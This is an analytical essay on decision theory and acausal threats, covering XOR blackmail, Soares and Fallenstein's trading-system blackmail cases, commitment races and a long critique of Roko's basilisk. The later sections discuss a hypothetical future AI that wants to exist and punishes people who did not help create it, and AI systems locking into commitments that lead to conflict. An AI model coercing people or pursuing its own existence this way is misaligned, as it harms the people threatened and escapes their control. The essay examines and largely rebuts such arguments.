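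How much a target gives up by refusing every distant offer also depends on what it believes. The figures in the table assume partners that certainly exist and are closely connected to the target. In Armstrong's two rooms, an agent that thinks its partner has a one in ten chance of existing gives up only 0.005 units by refusing to trade, a hundredth of what it would give up if it were certain. The second estimator, who put the difference at 0.1, gives up nothing by ignoring the party with the region, because its terms were too poor for her to accept anyway. But with the same difference of 0.1, she would break even on the traders' deal, where each unit she gave could bring her 10, and she would lose by ignoring any more generous deal.

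## Whether refusing threats protects the target

A target that refuses every threat could still be punished. Refusing protects it only if the distant party is less likely to threaten a target that would refuse, which depends on how that party decides whom to threaten.

### What a threat is worth to the threatener

Suppose that a distant party gains *G* if the target complies and spends *K* on punishing the target if it refuses. The party expects the target to comply with probability *r*. The threat is then worth *rG* − (1 − *r*)*K* to the party, which is positive only if

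*r* > *K* ÷ (*G* + *K*).

If *G* is 100 and *K* is 20, the party needs a probability above 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%. (This model and the next are only illustrations, since nobody knows what a distant party would gain or spend.)

A threat is worthwhile only against a responsive target. Threatening the steadfast target, which never complies, leaves the party 20 worse off. Threatening the enthusiastic target is also pointless, because that target does what the party wants anyway. If the target would do it unprompted with probability *r*₀, the party already expects *r*₀*G* without threatening, so threatening is worthwhile only if *r* exceeds (*K* + *r*₀*G*) ÷ (*G* + *K*). With *r*₀ at 10%, the threshold rises from 17% to 25%.

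The threshold depends heavily on the cost of punishing:

| Cost of punishing, if compliance is worth 100 | Probability of compliance needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

If a person has lowered her probability of complying to 2%, threatening her is not worthwhile for a party that must spend 20 to punish her, but it is still worthwhile for a party that can punish her for 1.

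A target doesn't have to refuse every time to deter threats. Suppose the party gains 100 when the target complies and loses 20 when it punishes a refusal. If the target complies 15% of the time, the party averages 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 20 = −2, so it does better not to threaten. But this works only if the target knows roughly how much the party loses by punishing. If the loss is actually 10, threatening benefits the party whenever the target complies more than about 9% of the time, and the party gains 6.5 on average from the same target. A target that can only guess at the loss should keep its compliance rate well below its best estimate of that threshold.

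The model also assumes that the party actually punishes refusals. A party that only bluffed would avoid *K*, but a target that could predict it accurately would know it was bluffing.

### When the threatener misjudges the target

Now suppose that the party threatens only targets it expects to comply, but misreads each kind of target with probability *e*. A refuser whom it mistakes for a complier suffers harm *H*. A complier whom it reads correctly pays *D*, and one whom it mistakes for a refuser pays nothing. A policy of refusing loses *eH* on average and a policy of complying loses (1 − *e*)*D*, so refusing is better only if

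*e* < *D* ÷ (*H* + *D*).

With *H* = 1,000 and *D* = 50, the limit is about 4.8%. If the party makes mistakes 1% of the time, refusers lose 10 on average and compliers lose 49.5. If it makes mistakes 10% of the time, refusers lose 100 and compliers lose 45.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she is quite sure that the victim will pay. (By the formula above, she would have to be 99.9% sure.)

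If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average. A policy of paying always loses $1,000, because in this version she never overlooks a victim who would pay. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing, even to a victim who is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 and the theory would recommend paying. (The paper gives this second rate as 0.011%, apparently a slip, since refusing would then lose only $110.)

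So refusing isn't always the better policy, even for an agent that judges policies instead of acts. When the harm is large compared with the demand, refusing is better only if the party's predictions are very good. A party can't necessarily exploit this by threatening enormous harm and asking for very little, because it gains less when it asks for less. If compliance were worth only 2 to it and punishing still cost 20, it would have to be more than 91% sure that the target would comply.

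A refuser's safety also depends on what other targets do. Suppose that half of all targets comply and the party misreads 5% of each kind. Of the targets it takes for compliers, 95% really would comply, so it threatens them all, including a few refusers. Now suppose that only one target in a hundred complies. Most of those it takes for compliers are then refusers it has misread, and the chance that such a target complies is

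0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495) = 16%.

This is just below the 17% threshold, so the party does better by threatening nobody. Widespread refusal can therefore protect even refusers whom a party mistakes for compliers, while a lone refuser among compliers is more exposed.

### The termite letter

Some demands would get money even out of people who never give in to a threat. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and greedy predictor finds out whether this is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of the following is true:

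- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains all this. Philosophers call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because if she pays she can infer that her house is sound and she has lost only $1,000, but if she refuses she can infer that she has lost $1,000,000.

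Suppose that the chance of termites is 1%, and consider the two policies before any letter arrives:

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

The termites do the same damage under both policies. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) points out that being willing to pay affects only the circumstances in which the predictor sends the letter. People who would pay get letters when their houses are sound, and people who would refuse get them when their houses are infested. Payers therefore lose $990 more on average than refusers.

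An earlier version of the case has much higher stakes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an AI system that plays the stock market and faces a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. A researcher sends it a message on the same terms, asking for $100 million. An evidential reasoner that gets the message prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays. But a policy of paying loses

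0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million

on average, while a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million.

Defenders of evidential decision theory often argue that an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough will stop treating her acts as evidence about their hidden causes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this doesn't help here, because the homeowner would pay even if she knew herself perfectly. She avoids paying only if she is so certain of refusing that she can't consider paying. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse. The causal theorist reasons that paying can't remove termites. The functional theorist supposes that her procedure had recommended paying, and finds that she might not have received the letter, but that this would not have changed whether she had termites.

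LessWrong's *Termite dilemma* reports that Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and does nothing to a homeowner who refuses to pay, so the letter isn't a threat relative to any sensible baseline. A target that had resolved only to refuse threats might therefore pay.

A distant party couldn't send such a letter, but the case shows a risk for anyone who trades with distant parties on evidential grounds. To use the pricing rule for offers, the homeowner has to estimate how much more likely her house is to be sound if she pays. A functional decision theorist puts this difference at zero, but an evidential decision theorist who has the letter puts it at 1, which makes $1,000 look like a bargain.

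### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a real threat, the Counterfactual Blackmail problem. An honest researcher, who can perfectly predict the trading system from its source code, has written a virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost the researcher and the system at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, during which the system can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and deploys the virus only if quite sure the system will pay.

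Once the virus is out, a system that follows causal decision theory pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. A system that would refuse never faces the choice, because deploying the virus against it would cost the researcher $150 million. By the formula above, even a researcher with no aversion to risk would need to be more than 60% sure of payment before deploying it.

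Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the system should choose updatelessly and refuse even when it sees the virus. They acknowledge that this may seem strange. They write that, in a sense, the system acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction.

### Schwarz's objection

Refusing can look absurd to somebody who has just received the demand. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you have a secret that would ruin you if it came out, and that you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because somebody who would refuse would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to a person who is already being blackmailed, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for them.

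He adds two conditions. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a follower of functional decision theory could end up in this position. You are also certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage future blackmailers.

Schwarz's example covers fewer cases than it seems to. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Refusing a $1 demand is then a better policy than paying only if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from fewer than one refuser in a million. If she makes this mistake once in a thousand times, refusing loses $1,000 on average, and functional decision theory recommends paying, as Schwarz does. When the error rate is low enough, however, the theory recommends ruin over losing $1, and his objection applies in full.

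Defenders of the theory reply that it should be judged by how often its followers end up in such a position. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* makes this argument about a starker case. An agent can take the left box for free or pay $100 to take the right one. A predictor has put a bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one, and it is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She looks and sees a bomb on the left. Under the theory, she should still take the left box, which kills her. The paper argues that agents with this policy virtually never see the bomb, and in every other case they keep both their lives and their $100.

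A reader commenting on Schwarz's post similarly argued that if predictors can make mistakes, situations in which causal decision theorists do better are possible, but less likely than those in which functional decision theorists do better. Schwarz accepted that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he didn't think this was the right test. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Causal decision theory does better by that test, because somebody who already faces a demand is better off paying. Schwarz admitted he couldn't prove that his test was better.

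Another reply, from a LessWrong user, is that the person facing the demand might be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, and that whether this person pays determines whether they are real. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself. His answer is convincing if the blackmailer has only studied his character, because then no second Schwarz exists to be confused with the first. It is less convincing if the blackmailer predicts people by running copies so detailed that each has the same evidence as the original.

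Schwarz is right that if the demand is real and nothing else depends on the answer, the person who pays ends up better off, whatever is true about policies. The policy-level reply is right that a disposition to refuse leads to smaller losses overall. These claims are compatible because one concerns a single act and the other a disposition. Both sides also agree, Schwarz explicitly, that a known refuser is less likely to be blackmailed. Refusing therefore protects people by making demands rarer, but it does not protect those who receive a demand anyway.

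An agent can get this protection without functional decision theory. Schwarz suggests giving a causal decision theorist different preferences, such as a pride so strong that she would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit. She then refuses because she wants to, and a blackmailer who understands her will look for another target. To make an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist who cares about what happens to other people.

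Schwarz also criticises how functional decision theory evaluates refusal. Under the theory, the evaluation of an act depends on what would happen if the theory *in general* recommended it, not just if this agent were disposed to perform it. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He therefore follows the theory by having children, and ends up much worse off than a causal decision theorist would.

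One reader objected that if each father's choice were certain to match his son's, the family would need an endless line of miserable ancestors. Schwarz replied that he meant the match was only probable, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which the theory's followers did better in this case. His example shows that an agent can go wrong by crediting its own choice with everything that depends on other people's similar choices, though it doesn't show that refusing threats is bad policy. A target shouldn't count on being safe just because many similar agents refuse. It has to consider whether the party would expect that particular target to refuse.

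### Threats that never arrive

Schwarz's argument for paying is much weaker when the blackmailer is a distant party. In his example, the victim has received a demand and can stop the harm by paying. A distant party can't send a demand, and paying can't cause it to hold back, so someone who shares Schwarz's causal view can ignore the threat.

An evidential decision theorist has more reason to worry, since complying might be evidence that the party will spare her. But she hasn't seen a threat, so for all she knows nobody has made one. She is like the player in front of the opaque box. If the party threatens only targets it expects to comply, refusing is evidence that it expected her to refuse and left her alone. With a 1% error rate and the earlier figures, refusing has an expected loss of 10. Complying loses 50 for certain, because she has to comply without waiting for a demand.

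Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists can all refuse a distant party that predicts well and threatens only those it expects to comply. They may disagree if the party punishes every refuser. Complying is then evidence that the target has escaped the harm, so an evidential decision theorist who takes such a party seriously might comply.

### Committing in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares note that causal and evidential decision theorists would both pay to bind themselves in advance against ordinary blackmail. If the target were bound to refuse, the blackmailer would gain nothing from her program. A functional decision theorist doesn't need to bind herself, since she already acts as she would have committed to act. Schwarz describes several non-standard theories that generalise this idea. If it is good to bind yourself to act like the agents who do well, perhaps you should choose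 those acts even when you are not bound.

The timing of a commitment matters a great deal to a causal decision theorist. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with their Retro Blackmail problem, in which the virus, demand and losses are the same as before, but the researcher has a copy of the system's *original* source code. The system can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains this code but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. The researcher takes this into account.

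The system would clearly benefit from rewriting itself to always refuse, because the researcher could work out from the original code that it would do this and wouldn't deploy the virus. But a causal reasoner sees no benefit in the change, because the researcher is predicting from the old code, and nothing the system does now can affect what that code implies. If the researcher predicted that the system would pay, the virus is coming anyway, and a system that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If the system is certain that the researcher's model of it would decline the change, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being changed.

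For a causal decision theorist, no commitment the target makes can affect what a distant party predicts, however early the target makes it, because the party never observes the target. The target also can't advertise that it refuses threats, the way governments and firms sometimes do. Refusing protects the target only if the party can work out that a target like this one would refuse. Resolving to refuse adds no protection unless it changes what the target would do under pressure.

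### Parties that punish every refuser

The discussion so far assumes that the party predicts what each target would do and threatens only those likely to comply. But a mugger, for example, seldom tries to predict how his victim makes decisions. A distant party might likewise be unable to tell targets apart, or it might have decided to punish all refusers without considering whether they would ever comply.

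In the earlier model with *H* = 1,000 and *D* = 50, if all parties are selective and misread 2% of targets, refusers lose 20 on average and compliers lose 49. But some parties may threaten everybody and punish every refuser. Once these make up about 3% of the total, complying becomes the better policy, because the expected loss from their punishments outweighs the protection that refusing gives against selective parties.

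A party that likes doing harm has a negative *K*, so the formula gives a threshold below zero and the party gains from punishing even a target that is sure to refuse. If it would also harm targets that comply, nothing the target does will help, and complying only adds to the loss.

Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that no decision theory is safe from somebody who punishes agents for the procedure they use, though they consider such problems unfair. For example, a mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to followers of evidential decision theory. Schwarz points out that if an engineer expected her agent to live among people who punished functional decision theorists, she would be wise not to build it to follow that theory.

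The charge of unfairness is a reasonable answer when comparing decision theories, since anybody can invent a punisher for any theory. It is no comfort to a target that might actually meet one. But a party that wants compliance has little reason to punish a decision procedure as such, because it pays *K* and gets nothing back. A party that punishes every refuser is more worrying, because it could profit if targets knew about its policy and gave in. Using the earlier figures, with the party's result first in each cell:

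| | Target refuses | Target complies |
|---|---|---|
| Party punishes every refuser | −20, −1,000 | 100, −50 |
| Party threatens only likely compliers | 0, 0 | 100, −50 |

Two outcomes in this table are stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. In the top right, the party punishes every refuser and the target gives in. In the bottom left, the party is selective, the target refuses, and nobody loses anything.

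There is some reason to expect the second outcome, because whatever the target's policy is, being selective is never worse for the party and leaves it 20 better off against a refuser. The party gains by punishing everybody only if this changes the target's policy. But if both sides are stubborn, the party loses 20 and the target loses 1,000, so the party can better withstand the clash. The table alone doesn't determine which of them should adapt to the other.

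### Races to commit first

Each side wants the other to adapt to it, so both have a reason to fix their policies early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this as a danger for "consequentialists", his term for agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anybody who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. Suppose two of them play Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other has to swerve, but if both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

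Concern for reputation usually discourages giving in to threats. A child might refuse to hand over his lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying. Distant agents have no reputation with each other, so they lack this reason to refuse.

Distant agents don't share a clock, but Kokotajlo explains that committing "first" refers to the order in which an agent learns about the other and makes choices as it reasons, not to clock time. An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment while still deciding what to do, and then adapts to it. A target that works out a distant party's policy before settling its own could therefore lose even if it lived a million years earlier.

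Committing quickly is dangerous because an agent may commit to something foolish after little thought. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war because they disagree about what bullying is. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other counts any demand for more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

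Two agents that refuse to give way can lose everything over a small disagreement. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of resources and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first values resources in proportion to their amount, and the second values them in proportion to the square root of their amount. The Nash solution gives the first agent 66.7 units, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8. If each agent insists on the solution that favours it, the first demands 66.7 and the second demands 38.2. These demands exceed the available resources by 4.9 units, so if both agents have committed never to give way, they get nothing.

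Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might see this coming and still rush to commit. As a group they would do better to learn more first, but each has an incentive to commit before it knows enough. He calls his claims strong but "weakly held". He also recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Toddlers fortunately can't make binding commitments, and Kokotajlo is glad that he couldn't make one either when, some years earlier, he resolved to be updateless from then on.

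Updateless decision theory does not fully solve the problem, even though an updateless agent never abandons a good policy because of what it has learned about the other side. According to *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), agents known to be updateless have a strategic advantage in these races, so the races may push agents to become updateless as soon as possible. An agent that does this hastily could end up with a version of the theory that works badly when the agent later becomes aware of new possibilities. Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs can also end up in conflict even if each follows its theory perfectly. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), one participant said they had read no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would come to share beliefs, or ideas of fairness, that let them coordinate well.

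*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew the argument. The author still thought the proposal might work in a more limited way, by keeping a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster if both sides race.

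The original argument has a weakness when applied to threats. If the target commits to refusing before it models the party, and the party commits to punishing refusers before it models the target, both resist influence and end up with the worst outcome in the table. Committing without modeling the party keeps the target from giving in to the threat, but doesn't stop the party from carrying it out.

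The more limited aim seems achievable in principle. The second agent in the example thinks the first deserves only 61.8 units. If the first demands 66.7, the second could accept 92% of the time instead of always refusing. The first agent would then expect 0.92 × 66.7 = 61.4 units, slightly less than it would get by asking for 61.8, so it gains nothing by asking for more. If it asks for 66.7 anyway because it sincerely believes this is fair, the two still reach a deal 92% of the time. This method is less useful against a threat that would be ruinous if carried out even once.

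*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) considers powerful AI systems that might be able to make credible commitments, for example by deploying agents that must follow instructions others can audit. One system could then commit to cooperating if and only if the other had made the same commitment. But the agenda also warns that credible commitments could worsen conflict by letting several parties lock in incompatible demands.

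One protocol would impose a delay before any commitment became binding. Each participant could then confirm or withdraw its commitment in light of what the others had decided. This would give two drivers in a game of chicken a chance to notice that both had thrown out their steering wheels. But agents with no contact can't observe each other's delays and have no common authority to enforce them. They would have to predict what the others would confirm, which could restart the race to commit first.

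## Whether a human could be threatened in this way

Most of the targets discussed so far have been idealised agents, such as a trading system whose source code a threatener can read. Humans are harder to predict and much worse at predicting others. The best-known attempt to apply distant threats to people is Roko's basilisk.

### What Roko claimed

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko considered a future superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's idealised, combined preferences. Roko suggested that because such an AI would want people to have worked harder on preventing global catastrophes, it might punish those who had known about these risks but hadn't given all their spare income to reducing them. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets, so merely reading it was supposed to be dangerous. In the version people usually discuss now, the AI needn't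 be benevolent. It wants to exist, and it punishes people who considered the threat but didn't help to create the AI.

According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, other LessWrong users promptly rejected this argument, and Roko was arguing *against* building this kind of AI. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates, Roko agreed and sided with the mob. Many later accounts instead claim that LessWrong accepted the argument, or that somebody used it to raise money. Much of the confusion came from the reaction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, who called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. Outsiders took the ban as a sign of belief, and members had little opportunity to correct them while the topic was banned. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never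 thought Roko was right, but thought it was wrong to spread an idea that its own author believed would harm its readers.

People today can affect whether a future AI exists, and it might later read records of what they did, so it isn't a distant party in the strict sense. But nothing the AI does can cause them to have acted differently. This one-way causal link makes its threat harder to dismiss on causal grounds than a threat from another universe. If a causal decision theorist were sure that the AI would punish her for not helping, helping would be an ordinary way to avoid harm. Her safety depends on whether the AI would have any reason to punish her.

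### Why punish anyone afterwards?

By the time the AI can punish anybody, people have already helped or failed to help, so punishing them uses up resources and can't change what they did. In a 2014 statement that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces, Yudkowsky calls this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. The obstacle is decisive if the AI follows causal decision theory. A person who knew the AI reasoned this way would know she had nothing to fear from it.

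An AI with a different decision theory might still carry out its threat. An updateless agent pays Omega after losing the coin toss because paying was part of the best policy, and it might punish someone for the same reason. Yudkowsky acknowledges that most challenges to the view that rational players must betray each other in a one-off prisoner's dilemma are also challenges to this objection to the basilisk.

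However, the AI would have to ignore a lot of what it knows. The threat is supposed to make the AI more likely to exist, but an AI deciding whether to punish somebody already exists. It has a reason to carry out the threat only if it evaluates its policy as though its existence were still in doubt. Some updateless agents might do this, but most theories of rational choice don't require it.

It is also unclear whether an AI would come to reason this way if it didn't start out doing so. One LessWrong user argued that a capable agent might well rewrite itself to honour acausal deals, but only deals that begin after the rewriting. The argument resembles the Retro Blackmail case, in which a causal reasoner saw no benefit in changing itself to influence a prediction based on its old code. An AI that becomes updateless can benefit from being predictable from then on, but by its original standards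 it gains nothing from punishing people for choices they made before it was built.

Horosphere, the LessWrong user who began taking the threat seriously after learning about functional decision theory, replied that this holds only if benefits are defined causally. That is correct, but an agent that starts out as a causal reasoner does define them causally, so the reply works only for an AI that already had an acausal decision theory when its developers finished building it. Nobody knows how likely that is, so this obstacle reduces the danger but does not remove it.

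### Why a bluff would be enough

Yudkowsky's other main argument applies even to an AI that is willing to follow through. Such an AI would prefer that people believe in the punishment and that it not have to punish anyone. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best by being trusted and then betraying the other. In the basilisk's case, the betrayal is not punishing anyone. To cooperate safely, the other player needs very strong knowledge of how the first one decides.

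The earlier figures for threats can show how this works. Suppose that a person's help is worth 100 to the AI and punishing a refusal costs it 20. Let *r* be the probability that she helps if the AI would really punish her, and *b* the probability that she helps if it is only bluffing. A policy of punishing is worth 100*r* − 20(1 − *r*) to the AI and a policy of bluffing is worth 100*b*, so punishing is the better policy only if

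100 × (*r* − *b*) > 20 × (1 − *r*).

| She helps if the threat is real | She helps if it is a bluff | Value of punishing | Value of bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16 | 30 |
| 30% | 20% | 16 | 20 |
| 30% | 10% | 16 | 10 |

In the top row, the person is easily frightened but can't tell a real threat from a bluff. The AI benefits from her fear but has no reason to punish her. Punishing her becomes worthwhile only if her chance of helping a bluffer is below 16%, which requires her to be fairly good at telling real threats from bluffs.

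A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why the AI couldn't reason that punishing people *slightly* increases the probability that they will help. It could, if the increase were real. If the AI lost only 1 by punishing, instead of 20, an increase of 0.7 percentage points would be enough to make punishing worthwhile. But a person whose beliefs about the AI come from old forum posts and her own imagination will have the same beliefs whether it punishes people or not. For her, *r* and *b* are equal, so punishing her would be a waste however little the AI lost by it.

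### What a person would have to know

Yudkowsky thinks a human could not tell an AI that would punish her from one that would only bluff. He wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to.

To be threatened in this way, a person would need to know what the AI wants and also work out whether it would carry out its threat. That depends on what the AI expects her to do, which depends on how well it thinks she can predict it. The AI would also have to recognise that she had worked this out correctly. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that simulating an AI in enough detail to make a specific conditional deal with it would take an enormous brain, and that "vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count". Its author would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying.

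It is also possible to learn about an agent by proving things about it, without fully simulating it. One anxious reader said that learning this made the subject "a bit more scary", since an argument seems easier to produce than a simulation. But FairBot could prove things about its opponent only because it had the opponent's code, and nobody has the code of a superintelligent AI that doesn't exist yet.

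In the counterfactual mugging, the player needs to know only the rule that Omega follows, and an honest Omega tells her what it is. A person thinking about the basilisk has only other people's guesses about the rule it would follow.

The AI may understand her extremely well, but this doesn't make up for her ignorance. If she can't distinguish threats from bluffs, a perfect predictor will predict that she can't.

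Yudkowsky's claim about human ability is a judgement he offered without proof. He also wrote that there were further obstacles, but he wouldn't describe them in case somebody found a way around them, so readers can't give them much weight. The obstacle he did describe doesn't depend on the others. It is the strongest objection because it applies to any AI that aims to gain by making people comply, whatever its decision theory.

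### Rival threats

Pascal's wager is the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The "many gods" reply is that some other god might punish us for that belief. The same reply applies to the basilisk. An AI might punish people who didn't help create it, but a rival AI might punish those who did, and a person today has no idea which, if either, will exist.

This reply works even if the two possibilities don't balance exactly. Suppose that helping would make a person worse off by 10 units and that either punishment would make her worse off by 1,000. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that the first AI would punish her for refusing, helping looks worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of 20. If she also thinks there is a 1.5% chance that a rival would punish her for helping, the net benefit falls to 5, which is less than the 10 she would lose by helping,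 so she should refuse. With losses of this size, she should refuse unless the first probability exceeds the second by more than one percentage point.

The worse the punishment, the more closely the probabilities have to balance. If either punishment would mean a loss of 1,000,000,000, a difference of more than one in a hundred million is enough to make helping worthwhile. Nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely, so the reply can't show that they cancel, and a person can't show which is larger.

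Her ignorance also matters to the threatener, because a threat is useful only if the target knows what she is supposed to do. If she can't tell which AI is threatening her or what would help it, frightening her is as likely to hinder the AI as to help it, so it has nothing to gain by punishing her. This version of the reply doesn't get weaker as the punishment gets worse.

One worried LessWrong user objected that if many parties make incompatible demands, a person will be punished whatever she does. That prospect might be upsetting, but it gives her no reason to obey any of them. The objection also assumes that every imaginable threatener exists and carries out its threats, which is the point in dispute. Some imaginable agents would instead reward people for refusing, and many more would take no interest in humans.

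### The dispute in 2026

In April 2026 Horosphere published *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, a long post arguing that these reassurances are weaker than they look. Horosphere rightly observed that LessWrong users agree that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans but give different reasons, none of them conclusive. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* had similarly said that no direct argument was available for what remains an open question. Readers gave Horosphere's post a score of −8, though their dislike doesn't show that it was wrong. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* wasn't popular either, and its author wondered whether readers disliked its technical answers or its assumption that worried people were suffering from anxiety.

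Horosphere's main argument is that a rough model of the AI might be enough. The only part of a superintelligent mind that affects whether it would punish a particular person is the part that considers the argument for punishing, and that argument is simple enough for a human to follow. If a human and an AI both work through it, perhaps they are running the same reasoning, like the two calculators that both show 7,336.

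This is partly right. A person can predict one of an agent's decisions without knowing everything about the agent, and coordination through a shared contract or a simple norm would rely on that. But whether the argument for punishing succeeds depends on how much the AI would lose by punishing, what other AIs would do in response, and whether humans can detect a bluff. An AI that bluffs can follow the argument as well as one that punishes, so a person can't tell from the argument alone which of them she is dealing with.

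Horosphere's post considers a version of this objection, in which the AI might think the argument through in a sealed-off part of its mind, as a human would, and then ignore the conclusion. Horosphere answers that, under a theory like functional decision theory, if the AI can reasonably ignore the conclusion, then the human was mistaken in thinking the argument sound. But this concedes the objection, because the human has to know whether the argument is sound *for the AI*, given everything the AI knows, and she can't learn that from a rough model.

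Horosphere also denies that rival threats cancel out. Nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but we can predict that it will usually value a queen more than a pawn. Similarly, even if we knew nothing else about an AI, we might predict that it will want to exist. The familiar version of the basilisk is also better known than its rivals, which might make it a natural point for different minds to converge on.

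A LessWrong commenter gave several answers in an earlier exchange:

- We understand the rules of chess and have watched a great many games. We have no comparable theory or experience of how superintelligent agents would make acausal deals.
- How famous an idea is among humans has very little effect on which AI gets built.
- "Wanting to exist" doesn't pick out one demand, because many different AIs might exist, and making one of them more likely makes others less likely.

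Horosphere replied that AIs without human values might act as a bloc, since they would all gain if people helped to create *some* such AI. The commenter saw no reason to expect this alliance, because those AIs would probably differ as much from each other as from AIs that care about humans. Some of them might also support a general norm against extortion, because extortion tends to leave everyone worse off.

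The commenter's argument is stronger, although Horosphere is right that the probabilities don't have to cancel. An AI could plausibly want to exist, just as a chess program could value its queen. But the threat also requires the AI to judge its policy as if it didn't yet exist, expect humans to detect bluffs, and find that punishing humans is the most efficient way to get what it wants. The chess analogy doesn't support any of these assumptions.

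Horosphere's last argument in the post is that if the punishment is bad enough, even a probability of 0.1% is too high to ignore, and a rational person who had already thought deeply about the subject would comply. This resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which an unarmed mugger talks his victim into handing over a wallet by promising ever larger rewards. Horosphere thinks the cases differ because many people expect superintelligent AI, while nobody expects a magical mugger. That difference is real, but it only makes the AI's existence more likely. The decision depends on how much compliance reduces the chance of being punished. If a person can't tell threats from bluffs, the AI has no reason to punish her for refusing, so complying doesn't make her any safer.

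Another LessWrong user had proposed writing out, as a program or something close to one, an agent that reasons its way into being blackmailed, and then checking whether each step is rational. Horosphere gave two reasons for not having worked through specific possible worlds in this way. No single world would settle the matter, because what counts is how common each kind is, and Horosphere didn't want to become "more deeply entangled". The second reason is understandable in someone who fears the answer, but it leaves the case for the basilisk resting on a verbal argument that nobody has turned into a working model.

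### Reasoners more capable than humans

Most of this reassurance depends on human limitations. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human goals. The argument about human ignorance would then no longer apply. The commenter thought that fully understanding the issue would require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without superintelligent help.

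The worry is reasonable, because an AI's ability to understand threats could make it a better target than any human. An AI that could model a distant party in detail might be able to tell real threats from bluffs. This would move it from the top row of the earlier table towards the bottom one, where punishing is worthwhile. It might also be able to estimate how common different rivals are, so that their demands no longer looked like noise.

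A more capable reasoner would also be better at protecting itself. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that anyone able to simulate a blackmailing AI would probably know how to trade with agents that don't blackmail. Such a reasoner could also adopt a policy of refusing threats, though this protects it only from threateners that choose their targets selectively. Humans are also protected without any policy, because they don't know enough for a threat against them to be worth carrying out.

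### Reading the argument and acting on it

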